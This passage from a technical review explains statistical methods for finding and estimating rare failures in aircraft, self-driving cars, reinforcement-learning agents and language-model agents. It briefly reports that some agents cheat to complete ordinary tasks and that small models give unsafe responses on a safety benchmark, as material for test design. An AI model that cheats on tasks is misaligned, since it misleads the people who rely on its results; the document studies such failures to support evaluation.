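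The weights don't correct errors in the surrogate, because the final sum uses the surrogate's predictions, not the real system's results. A failure region the surrogate missed adds nothing to the estimated probability of failure. The grid is also practical only for a few inputs. With 500 values for each of ten wind pushes, it would have about 10²⁷ points.

### One failure mode at a time

Lipkis and Agogino build their sampler from the output of AST. They add random disturbances around the most likely failure, and the weighted average estimates the probability of the whole *failure mode*, the group of similar failures around that one. With several modes, the sampler picks one at random for each run. They also extend the method to a trained policy, which chooses the centre of the next disturbance based on the current state.

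In the test, an aircraft approaches a runway while gusts push it sideways, and it fails if it lands too far from the centre line on either side. The aircraft never corrects its course, so the true failure probability can be calculated, and it is 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. A policy trained for 25,000 runs learned to cause failures on both sides. Ten million weighted runs then gave an estimate of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19% too low, with a standard error of 42% of the estimate. Random testing would need about 250 trillion runs to get within 10%.

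The standard error is probably large because the sampler draws starting positions at their natural frequency. In a typical failing run, the aircraft starts about 5.3 standard deviations off the centre line, and only one or two of the ten million runs start that far out. A better sampler would also draw bad starting positions more often, and a predictor trained on past failures can help it do so.

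Lipkis and Agogino warn that such estimates tend to be too low, and consistently are when the policy hasn't finished training. They suggest using plain random runs to get an independent upper bound. This is sound advice, but the bound is loose for very rare failures. Ten million random runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10 million, which is about a million times their estimate.

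### Crash rates for self-driving cars

A long drive through traffic involves thousands of disturbances. If the sampler changes the probabilities of all of them, the weight is a product of thousands of ratios, and its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the drive. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, avoid this by changing very few. Nearly all the time, the other cars drive as people do in recorded traffic. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre. If human drivers would make that manoeuvre once in 1,000 such moments and the network sets its probability to 0.5, a step in which the car makes it has a weight of 0.002. Every step in which all the cars follow the human driving probabilities has a weight of 1.

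The network's reward is zero for a run without a crash. For a run with a crash, the reward is lower the more that crash adds to the variance of the estimate. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because most steps contain no danger and obscure the few that matter. Feng and colleagues' *dense* version deletes the uncritical steps from the training data and connects the remaining ones. In a related task, training the surrounding cars to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the steps, and only the dense version learned anything. They also found that the estimated crash rate was too low if the network generated its own training runs, so they used a fixed policy instead.

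The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence. On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual ones.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
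| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic as in ordinary traffic, but the speed-up was only 2,100-fold because the weights varied. Feng and colleagues checked this estimate against 234 million simulated drives in ordinary traffic, and the crash rates and types agreed. At a crash rate of 1.58 in 10 million, those drives contained only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could easily have missed a rare type of crash. Nobody can drive a real car through 25 million tests, so the speed-ups on the tracks were calculated from the estimated crash rate. If the 156 tests missed a common kind of crash, the true rate is higher and the speed-up smaller.

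The method also assumes that recorded traffic represents the roads the car will use, and that other drivers' behavior depends only on current positions and speeds. Only the other vehicles and the road layout vary, so the estimate doesn't include crashes caused by fog or a faulty sensor. If the measure of danger doesn't capture the risk in some situation, the other cars behave naturally there, and the resulting crashes keep their natural frequency. This avoids enormous weights, but the tests will hardly ever produce such a crash.

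### When the disturbance model is uncertain

The disturbance model p appears in every weight, so errors in p carry over into all of these estimates. Moss and colleagues stress that their estimate for the runway detector depends largely on the approach angles and distances they assumed, and they suggest replacing these with recorded flight data.

Estimating the failure probability can take a lot of data. Suppose a tester knows that the pushes in the wind-drift example are independent and normal with mean 0, but has to estimate their standard deviation from measured gusts. About 190 gusts are enough to do this to within 10%. But if the true value could be between 0.9 and 1.1, the failure probability could be between 1.2 and 28 in 100,000. Getting a standard error of 10% on the failure probability takes about 12,000 gusts, although the simulation needs only 430 runs. This is a favourable case,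 because pushes of 1.2 are common and the data will contain many of them. If a failure depends on one push of 5, the tester has to guess the shape of the distribution's tail, where there is almost no data.

Lipkis and Agogino note that with importance sampling, a tester can reweight existing runs for a different disturbance model without simulating anything again. This makes it easy to check how much the failure probability depends on the model. If the standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, the same 430 runs give the new failure probability with a standard error of about 10%. Reweighting works only for modest changes. If gusts persist, with a correlation of 0.8 between one push and the next, the failure probability is about 5%, but the reweighted estimate has infinite variance. The tester then has to draw new runs from a sampler with persistent gusts.

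An estimate too uncertain to compare with a threshold such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour can still be useful for comparing two designs. If an engineer improves the craft so that it fails at a drift of 13 instead of 12, the new design fails about a fifth as often as the old one when the standard deviation is 0.9, and about a third as often when it is 1.1. The old design's failure probability changes by a factor of 23 over that range, but the new design is better throughout.

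## Learning from weaker agents which tests will fail

A tester who wants to draw dangerous starting positions more often than they naturally occur first has to know which ones are dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict this. They tested agents trained by reinforcement learning either to drive a simulated car around a track or to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet.

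A *start* is everything the simulator fixes before the first step, such as the shape of the track or the angles of the humanoid's joints. A *failure predictor* is a function V(x) giving the probability that a run from start x ends in failure. V(x) can be strictly between 0 and 1 because chance events during the run also affect the outcome. The failure probability P is the average of V(x) over all starts, weighted by how often each naturally occurs.

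### Too few failures to learn from

One of the agents trained for 300,000 episodes (runs) and then failed about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran it for 30,000 random episodes would have a 76% chance of seeing no failures. Even with as many test episodes as training episodes, that chance would be 6.5%.

A network needs examples of failures to learn to recognise dangerous starts, and collecting 100 failures of this agent would take about 11 million episodes. By then the tester would hardly need the predictor, because 100 failures are already enough to estimate the failure rate with a relative standard error of 10%.

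Uesato and colleagues instead trained the predictor on episodes from earlier versions of the same agent. An agent that is still learning fails much more often, and the start and outcome of every episode can be logged during training, so collecting the examples requires no extra episodes. The method assumes that the finished agent tends to fail from the same kinds of starting conditions as its weaker predecessors.

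### Finding a failure and estimating the rate

To find a failure, the tester draws many starting conditions from the usual distribution, predicts the risk of failure for each, and runs only the one with the highest predicted risk. If that run passes, the tester draws a new batch. The method relies on predictions taking much less time or computation than runs.

Estimating the rate takes importance sampling, with each failure weighted by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how often a start naturally occurs and q(x) is how often the tester draws it. The best choice of q is proportional to

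p(x) × √V(x).

The square root comes from minimising the variance. A run from start x adds p(x)/q(x) to the total if it fails and nothing if it passes, so the average square of what a run adds is the sum of p(x)²V(x)/q(x) over all starts. Drawing one start slightly more often lowers its term at a rate of p(x)²V(x)/q(x)². At the best allocation this rate is the same for every start, since otherwise the tester could lower the variance by moving runs from one start to another. This makes q(x) proportional to p(x)√V(x).

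Suppose that 99% of starts are ordinary and fail once in a million runs, while 1% are risky and fail once in a hundred. The overall failure rate is about 1 in 9,900. Frequency times the square root of the failure rate is 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 for the ordinary starts and 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 for the risky ones, so the rule puts about half of the runs on the risky starts. Estimating the overall failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value then takes about 39,000 runs, compared with 990,000 for plain sampling.

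A tester can follow this rule without listing the starts. In the example, the program can draw starts as usual, keep every risky one, and keep one ordinary start in a hundred at random. A failure from a risky start then counts as 0.02 of a failure, and one from an ordinary start counts as 2.

In this example, sampling in proportion to V(x) itself, the more obvious choice, has exactly the same variance as plain sampling. Risky starts would get 99% of the runs, and the rare failure from an ordinary start would count as 101 failures. With 10,000 runs per campaign, about one campaign in 10,000 would include such a failure, and its estimate would be about 100 times too high. Nearly all the other estimates would be about 1% too low on average. That error is harmless here only because ordinary starts cause 1% of the failures, which a tester can't know beforehand.

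If the start completely determines the outcome, V(x) is either 0 or 1, so it equals its own square root. The rule then gives the perfect sampler, which draws from the distribution over failures.

### The speed-ups

Uesato and colleagues compared both uses with plain random testing. The table gives the median speed-ups.

| Task | Finding a failure | Estimating the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 198 times | 14 times |
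| Humanoid | 3,100 times | 34 times |

For an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes, a 3,100-fold speed-up would mean finding a failure after about 35 episodes. The researchers say testing takes minutes to hours instead of days.

A tester can find a failure by running only risky starts, but the failure rate also includes failures from safer starts, so prediction speeds up estimating the rate less. With a perfect predictor in the worked example, always running a risky start would find a failure after 100 runs on average instead of 9,900, which is 99 times faster, but estimating the rate is only 26 times faster.

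They also used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 agents. Plain sampling is bad at this because most good agents don't fail at all in a test of practical length. After 10,000 episodes, an agent that fails once in 20,000 has a 61% chance of showing no failures, and one that fails once in 110,000 has a 91% chance. Testing with the predictor produces enough failures to tell such agents apart, so its estimates led to better choices for the same number of episodes.

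### Do strong agents fail where weak ones did?

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, tried the ranking method on three other agents, one that parked a car, one that made a humanoid walk, and one that drove around a track using camera images. On each task, random starts produced about one failure in 100 tests. Starts chosen by ranking produced 13 in parking and five in driving, but still only one for the humanoid.

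The earliest training failures don't help predict where the finished agent will fail, because at that stage the agent acts almost at random and fails wherever it starts. The best predictors excluded the first 50% of the training episodes for parking, 10% for the humanoid and 30% for driving.

Biagiola and Tonella also continued training each agent from the starting conditions in which it had failed. Every agent learned to succeed from them, so these failures were avoidable, whereas adaptive stress testing (AST) often returns unavoidable collisions.

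A more direct check of the assumption is to run the finished agent from the starts in its own training log. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, did this for the same three tasks. Outcomes changed for 2% of the starts in parking, 8% for the humanoid and 10% in driving. These percentages look small, but most starts passed both times. The picture is different for the failures alone, as these approximate shares, calculated from their counts, show:

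| Task | Logged failures that the finished agent repeated | Finished agent's failure rate over all logged starts | Finished agent's failures from starts that had passed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 1.4% | 30% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 6.6% | 57% |
| Driving | 62% | 12.8% | 44% |

The assumption therefore holds in part. The finished parking agent was nearly 30 times as likely to fail from a start where an earlier version had failed as from the average start. On the other two tasks, the ratio was about five or six. But 30% to 57% of the finished agent's failures came from starts where the logged run had passed. Some of these differences are due to chance, because the humanoid and driving simulators can give different results from the same start, and Xu and colleagues ran each start only once.

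Replaying old failures is a poor substitute for a predictor. Biagiola and Tonella trained a second set of agents on easier versions of the tasks, which made the agents more robust to the failures in their logs. Replaying those failures did no better than random testing on parking and the humanoid. After the earliest episodes were removed, the logs held only 17 failures for parking and 13 for driving, too few for a predictor that learns only from passes and failures.

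They dealt with this by training the predictor on how close each episode came to failing, such as how far the car strayed from the centre of the track. A search guided by this predictor found 12 failures in 100 tests of the humanoid and 10 in driving, while the same search with a pass–fail predictor found three on each task. In parking, both searches found three. A graded measure therefore helps in learning from past runs, as it helps a falsifier, because near misses are much more common than failures.

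### Better predictors and better searches

A tester can also search for the tests with the highest predicted risk instead of picking the worst of a random batch. Biagiola and Tonella did this with a genetic algorithm that started from training failures and altered them. It found 27 failures in parking, 4 for the humanoid and 42 in driving, well above what ranking random batches found in all three.

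The driving result probably overstates the benefit. Xu and colleagues point out that such a search can return to the failures it started from, so they count a failure only if its start doesn't match that of a failure already in the log. With a pass–fail predictor and this counting rule, the genetic algorithm found an average of 0.4 new failures in 50 driving tests, while simple ranking found 4.2. The search still helped in parking, where it found 5.4 new failures and ranking found 2.0.

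Their own predictor, DreamTest, replaces the single pass–fail judgement with a *world model*, a network that predicts how a run unfolds step by step. It learns from the observations and actions in the training log. For each candidate start, it generates several imagined runs and combines their predicted outcomes into one score. The table gives the average number of new failures in 50 tests when the tester simply runs the highest-ranked starts:

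| Task | Random starts | Pass–fail predictor | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Humanoid | at most 4 | 11.6 | 12.7 |
| Driving | fewer than 1 | 4.2 | 7.7 |

The difference between the two predictors is statistically significant only in parking. For the humanoid, imagining the run barely improved prediction accuracy, probably because the initial pose and joint speeds largely determine whether it falls. In parking and driving, the outcome depends more on what the agent does during the run.

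These gains are far below 198 or 3,100, but they don't contradict the DeepMind results. Even if every test began from a start where the agent is certain to fail, the speed-up over random testing could be at most one divided by the failure rate. If an agent fails from 1.4% of starts, the limit is about 70 times. The very large speed-ups are possible only for agents that rarely fail, and the later studies tested agents that fail fairly often.

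### Predictors for a different system

Weaker versions of an agent share most of its training, so it is less obvious that a predictor would work for a system with a different design. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at Waymo found evidence that it can (*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, 2022). They trained a "difficulty model" on simulated collisions and near misses by several planners under development. Its input was ten-second segments of recorded driving, and only incidents attributable to the planner counted.

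They then used the model to select training data for a new planner that learned by imitating recorded driving. Training on a tenth of the data, weighted toward the difficult pieces, cut the planner's collisions by 15% compared with training on everything, even though the model's own training data included no driving by this planner. This suggests that some situations are hard for very different planners, but the evidence is indirect for testers, because a scene can be useful for training even if the planner doesn't fail in it.

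Other failures are specific to one system. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) describes two planners that each failed 51.43% of adversarial driving tests. One planner's collisions were mostly side impacts, while the other's were spread evenly over the front, side and rear. A predictor trained on the first planner might rank the second planner's dangerous starting conditions badly, even though their failure rates are the same.

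### When the predictor is wrong

A predictor trained on weak agents will nearly always overstate the risk, because those agents failed more often, but this doesn't matter much. The search for a failure uses only the predictor's ranking of the starts. In estimation, the tester draws starts in proportion to the square roots of the predictions, so multiplying every prediction by ten leaves the sampler unchanged. Even a badly wrong predictor doesn't bias the estimate as long as every dangerous start has some chance of being drawn, because the outcomes come from runs of the finished agent.

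Errors in the ratio between starts cost runs. In the worked example, suppose the weaker agents failed from 50% of the risky starts and 1% of the ordinary ones. The predicted ratio is then 50 to 1, when the true ratio for the finished agent is 10,000 to 1. The ranking is still right, and the method still needs about six times fewer runs than plain sampling. If the ranking is reversed, the method becomes much worse than plain sampling, which needs 990,000 runs:

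| Predicted risk of risky starts compared with ordinary ones | Runs needed, using the predictor for every run | Runs needed, using it for half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1 (correct) | 39,000 | 51,000 |
| 50 to 1 | 157,000 | 266,000 |
| 1 to 100 (reversed) | 9.7 million | 1.8 million |

The last column shows the benefit of running plain sampling in parallel, one of the safeguards that Uesato and colleagues describe. If every second run is random, the search for a failure never takes more than about twice as long as random testing alone. The random runs also turn the sampler into a defensive mixture, in which no weight in the estimate exceeds 2. When the predictor is good, this safeguard raises the number of runs needed from 39,000 to 51,000.

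Without it, the tester may not notice that anything is wrong. With the reversed ranking and a budget of 39,000 runs, about two in three campaigns would record no failures. The missing left-hand failures in the wind-drift example were just as hard to detect. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) proves more generally that a sampler can miss an important failure region without the tester noticing.

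The other safeguard is to give high risk scores to starts for which the predictor has little data, because overrating a safe start wastes some runs, but underrating a dangerous one can hide failures. This does not help when the finished agent has forgotten how to handle a start that its predecessors handled easily. The log then contains many similar starts, all of them passes, so the predictor gives the start a low score with high confidence. Such starts are not unusual, according to the table of repeated failures. Plain sampling can still find them, but only at their natural rate.

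A tester without a training log has to learn where the failures are from the finished system. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* does this by fitting a surrogate model while it explores the possible initial states. Such a method doesn't depend on weaker versions of the system, but it still has to find some failures, or graded signs of them, before it can concentrate test runs where failures are likely.

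### Starts, not steps

The predictor chooses where a run begins, and everything after that happens at its natural frequency. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) groups the DeepMind method with others that control a small set of fixed parameters. Choosing the start doesn't help in the wind-drift example, because the craft always begins from the same position and the failures depend entirely on the ten pushes. Even a perfect predictor would predict a failure probability of 7.4 in 100,000 for every run, so sampling by its predictions would be the same as plain sampling. A tester could treat all ten pushes as part of the start, but a long drive through traffic has thousands of disturbances, and a predictor would need far more examples to learn from them.

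The weights stay simple if the sampler changes only the start of a run. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), which tests a control policy for the four-legged robot Go2, such a run has a single weight instead of a product with one factor per step.

Running the dangerous starts on a real robot is riskier than running them in simulation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that importance sampling and splitting are designed to provoke many failures, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

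A tester who controls every step can still learn from weaker versions, but needs a different method. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, say that the DeepMind predictor doesn't apply to problems where the disturbances come one after another. They reuse the adversaries trained against earlier versions. For each new version, they train a new adversary network alongside the old ones, and another small network learns how much to rely on each of them in a given situation.

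One experiment used a simulated car whose blind spot shrank from 30 degrees to 6 degrees over ten versions, while the adversary controlled a pedestrian. Reusing the old adversaries cut the training steps by more than a factor of ten in some cases. In a simpler grid game, where the system under test improved through training, the reduction reached 50% on some versions.

When the systems in the grid game were equally capable but behaved differently, the same method needed more steps than training an adversary from scratch. Corso and Kochenderfer then had the program learn to map between the old system's situations and the new one's, which saved up to half of the steps. The simplest form of reuse, retraining only the last layer of the previous adversary's network, usually produced a weaker adversary than training from scratch, even when the system under test was an improved version of the last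 one.

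## Choosing which language model tests to repeat

A language model agent can fail a task on one run and complete it on the next, even when the tester changes nothing. The model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, and one different word early in a run can lead the agent to a different file or tool. A single pass is therefore weak evidence, and a tester with a fixed budget has to decide how often to run each task.

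The best current agents fail some tests so rarely that a few runs will probably miss the failures. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. By the 3/p rule, a tester needs about 375 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it cheat at least once. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. At a rate of 0.8%, five runs have a 4% chance of showing any cheating.

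An agent that cheats in an average of 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios might cheat equally often in all of them, in which case it doesn't matter which one the tester repeats. If it cheats in only one scenario, it cheats there 20% of the time, and 14 runs of that scenario give about a 95% chance of seeing it cheat at least once. A tester who doesn't know which scenario it is, and runs all 25 equally often, needs 350 runs for the same chance.

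### Letting early results guide later runs

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, treat choosing which test to repeat as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler must learn which slot machine pays best while playing. Each task is a machine, and each failure is a payout. They used 824 recorded runs of 70 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and has to follow company policy. Each task had between 6 and 17 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer.

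Each task has a fixed impact score for how much a failure would matter. It is 5 if the task involves an irreversible action, 4 if it changes a booking and involves payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 for looking something up.

Their method, *Thompson sampling*, keeps a probability distribution over each task's failure rate. Before every run, the program draws one random value from each distribution, multiplies it by the task's impact score, and runs the task with the largest product. The result then updates that task's distribution. A task with few runs has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws a high value and gets another try. The distributions are beta distributions, with a mean of a/(a + b), where

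a = 1 + 2q + failures so far

b = 1 + 2(1 − q) + passes so far

Here q is a failure probability that the program predicts from features of the task, such as whether it involves a payment or a date change. The program refits this prediction to the results from all tasks after every run. The prediction counts as much as two runs, so a task's own results soon outweigh it. An untried task with a q of 0.7 has a mean failure probability of 0.6. If q stays the same, three passes lower the mean to 0.34. For a task with an impact score of 5, the expected product is still 1.7, which is higher than a lookup task can reach.

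To compare methods, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed the recorded runs. When a method chose a task, the program returned one of that task's stored results, until none were left. The table gives the total impact of the failures each method found, as a percentage of what an oracle with advance access to every result could find.

| Method | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
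| Equal allocation | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest failure rate × impact | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling without task features | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with task features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

Equal allocation used about a third of its runs on the 24 tasks that never failed, compared with 3% for Thompson sampling at the smallest budget. But a simple rule, the third method in the table, achieves most of the gain at 50 runs. It treats untried tasks as certain to fail and picks a task at random one time in ten. At 50 runs it trails the full method by 10 points of impact, equal to two failures with the top score, and at 100 runs it is slightly ahead. Thompson sampling has a clear advantage only at the middle budgets, where the task features add nothing.

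### Why this isn't evidence about rare failures

GPT-4o failed these tasks in 351 of 824 runs, or 43%. This count follows from the oracle's results. Its first 300 failures have a total impact of 1,006, and all of its failures together have 1,057. Given its totals at smaller budgets, the remaining failures can only have an impact of 1 each, so there are 51 of them.

At 50 runs, Thompson sampling found about 44 failures and equal allocation about 22. The rest of the difference comes from impact, which averaged about 4.9 per failure for Thompson sampling and 2.9 for equal allocation. Equal allocation runs every task once before it repeats any, so its 22 failures came from 22 different tasks. Thompson sampling's 44 came almost entirely from tasks with the top score, and probably from far fewer than 22 of them. An engineer who wants to fix the agent might therefore prefer the 22 failures from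 equal allocation. Finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure, as Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge, and adaptive stress testing has the same weakness.

Some tasks that an agent keeps failing may be broken. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, cite an OpenAI audit of 138 frequently failed tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The audit found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. A method that favours tasks with many failures would use much of its test budget on these faulty tasks.

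When an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, the early results are usually all passes, so Thompson sampling moves away from the tasks it has run most, much as equal allocation does. If one scenario in 25 causes all the cheating and the impact scores are equal, both methods take more than 100 runs on average to find the first failure. Task features don't help before then, because a prediction fitted only to passes can't tell the tasks apart. After the first failure, Thompson sampling can concentrate on the scenario that caused it.

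The recorded runs also can't show how often the 24 "safe" tasks fail. A typical task had about 12 runs, and 12 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 22%.

As with SafePlanner's tests, the share of adaptively chosen runs that fail isn't the overall failure rate. At the smallest budget, about 88% of Thompson sampling's runs failed, twice the rate in the full set. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, that scores from such runs need a correction. To estimate the average failure rate most efficiently, a tester should also give each task runs in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the task's failure rate. A task that fails half the time then gets five times as many runs as one that fails 99% of the time, whereas Thompson sampling would run the second task more.

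### Failures that five responses miss

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, studied tests that pass at first and fail later. They took 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark of requests that laws or company policies forbid, and collected five responses to each from two small models. In a separate run, they collected 150 responses to each prompt.

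| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 5 responses | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 150 responses | 1,554 | 290 |

The overall failure rate barely changed, because 28,470 responses are enough to estimate an average. But the number of prompts that had failed at least once doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 10% chance of failing at least once in five responses and a 95% chance in 150. A benchmark score based on five responses per prompt can therefore be accurate even when most of the prompts that can cause a failure didn't fail during the test.

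Broadwater and Broadwater then tried to predict which of the prompts with no failures in five responses would fail in the longer run. They trained a predictor (boosted decision trees) on the short run, using the meaning and wording of each prompt, and scored only prompts whose category of request was missing from the training data. Of Qwen's 4,923 prompts with no early failures, 16.0% failed in the longer run. Among the tenth ranked riskiest, 40.8% failed, which is 2.54 times the overall rate. For Gemma, the ratio was 1.87.

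Much simpler rankings did nearly as well. Ranking prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed gave a ratio of 2.40 for Qwen and 1.68 for Gemma. The 95% interval for the learned ranking on Qwen is 2.30 to 2.81, which includes 2.40, so the difference there is small enough to ignore. A tester can get most of the benefit by choosing prompts similar to known failures.

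Both rankings are compared with a random choice of prompts, which is a weak baseline. Giving 150 responses to each of a tenth of Qwen's remaining prompts takes about 74,000 responses, enough to give every remaining prompt 15 more. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 54% chance of failing at least once in 15 responses, but the learned ranking put only a quarter of the hidden failures in its top tenth. For a prompt that fails 1% of the time, the chance is 14%. The ranking would find about 20% of such prompts if it put a quarter of them in its top tenth and 150 responses revealed 78% of those. By this rough estimate, concentrating the responses finds more failures only among prompts that fail less than about 2% of the time. The ranking may do better, since it probably places prompts that fail more often higher.

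Another problem is the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which labeled each response as safe or a failure. One of the researchers graded 200 responses by hand, agreed with the judge on 80%, and rated about one in five of the judge's failures as safe. Repeating a prompt makes at least one such error more likely. If the judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, then 150 responses to a perfectly safe prompt have a 14% chance of producing a "failure". Some of the hidden failures may be such mistakes, and the ranking may partly reflect which prompts the judge tends to mislabel.

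Each test was also a single prompt and response, so the study doesn't cover agents that use tools over many steps. Broadwater and Broadwater say that their ranking can't certify a model as safe, and about three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth.

### Predicting failure from the task

A tester who could predict failures before any run wouldn't have to wait for the first one. Krsteski and Meyer tried this with 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks and the results of 497 agents. They gave each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and chose the values that best fit the results under the formula

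probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

An agent whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty, β, succeeds 73% of the time. The researchers predicted β from the task description alone. A language model reasoned through each task without attempting it, and smaller models measured how predictable each word of that reasoning was, on the theory that harder tasks produce less predictable text. They estimate that this takes about 4% of the tokens needed to run each task ten times.

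Combined with other features, such as the length and structure of the task description, the method's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.399 with the actual difficulties. For benchmarks missing from the training data, the correlation fell to 0.225. In a closely related test, the method picked the harder of two tasks about two times in three when they came from a familiar benchmark, and about 60% of the time when they came from an unfamiliar one. This helps a little in choosing where to start, but it wouldn't reliably find the one bad scenario in 25.

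Published scores often make such predictors look better than this. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen passing one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Krsteski and Meyer found that a predictor that assigned every task the same difficulty still scored 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task.

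An agent's past results, or those of a similar agent, are a better guide. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) used records of two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each attempting the same 500 programming tasks ten times. The two models' success rates on individual tasks had a correlation of 0.863. This supports the assumption behind predictors trained on weaker agents, that the same tasks tend to be hard for different agents.

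They used this to solve as many tasks as possible on a fixed budget. With 2 million tokens, taking the tasks in turn solved 53. Taking them in order of the other model's success rate, adjusted for token use, solved 167, and Thompson sampling solved 162. A tester looking for failures could reverse this ranking. The savings would be smaller in practice, because the ranking used each task's average token use, which a tester wouldn't know beforehand. The other agent also has to be similar to the one being tested. When the past results came from older Llama models in a different agent framework, Thompson sampling solved 46 tasks with them and 53 without them.

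### Predicting failure partway through a run

A tester who could tell early that a run would pass could stop it and use the remaining budget for other runs. Several predictors that monitor agents as they work have reported AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues argue that much of this performance comes from recognising hard tasks. In one of their examples, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten runs and another in only one of ten. A predictor that assigns a risk of 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second has an AUROC of 0.90 without using any information from the runs, but it can't identify which runs of either task will fail.

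Failing runs were compared only with passing runs of the same task by the same model. In the first few steps, the predictors mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Scores usually rose later in the run. In one set of records, for example, the score rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.60 after ten.

Prediction also gets harder as agents get better. Across 17 models, the AUROC for runs of the same task was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49, no better than guessing, for the two strongest. In simulations, stopping unpromising runs early solved more tasks only when the AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

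Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found something similar with five open-weight models, the largest being Kimi K2.6, on long web research tasks. At every step, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Halfway through a run, neither this rating nor any other signal they tried had an AUROC above 0.60 on average, even though their comparisons mixed easy and hard tasks. At the last step, the AUROC of the stated confidence reached 0.85. They attribute the difference to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, the agent changed its search strategy at least once in 87% of runs, and confidence in an abandoned strategy is a poor guide to whether the final answer is right. Finishing each run and retrying when the final confidence was low gave better results than stepping in halfway.

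Some studies have found early signals of failure. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted failure from a model's internal activations after the first round of interaction, and saved computation by stopping the runs they expected to fail. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, a 2026 study of agents with unreliable tools, a simple statistical model predicted later failures from the first tool call alone. Both signals may partly reflect the task rather than the individual run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on activations and got an average AUROC of about 0.51, close to chance, on runs of the same task, although the probes could identify almost perfectly which code repository the agent was working on. A signal that reflects only the task can help a tester choose tasks, but it cannot help them decide which runs of the same task to stop.

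A tester can also repeat only part of a run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted two coding agents from intermediate points of their failed runs and measured how often they then succeeded, which shows where the chance of success fell sharply. They also asked four leading language models to mark the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the marked steps, the chance of success didn't drop, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. Restarting takes many more runs than asking a language model, but the model's answer is a poor guide to where to restart.

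## Which assumptions hold for language model agents

A tester who repeats risky tasks learns which tasks an agent fails, but leaves the events within each run to chance. Adaptive stress testing (AST) and importance sampling control those events. Most of the evidence for them comes from aircraft, cars and small control tasks, so the case for using them on agents depends on five premises:

1. A tester can reset a run and replay it up to any point.
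2. The disturbances have known probabilities.
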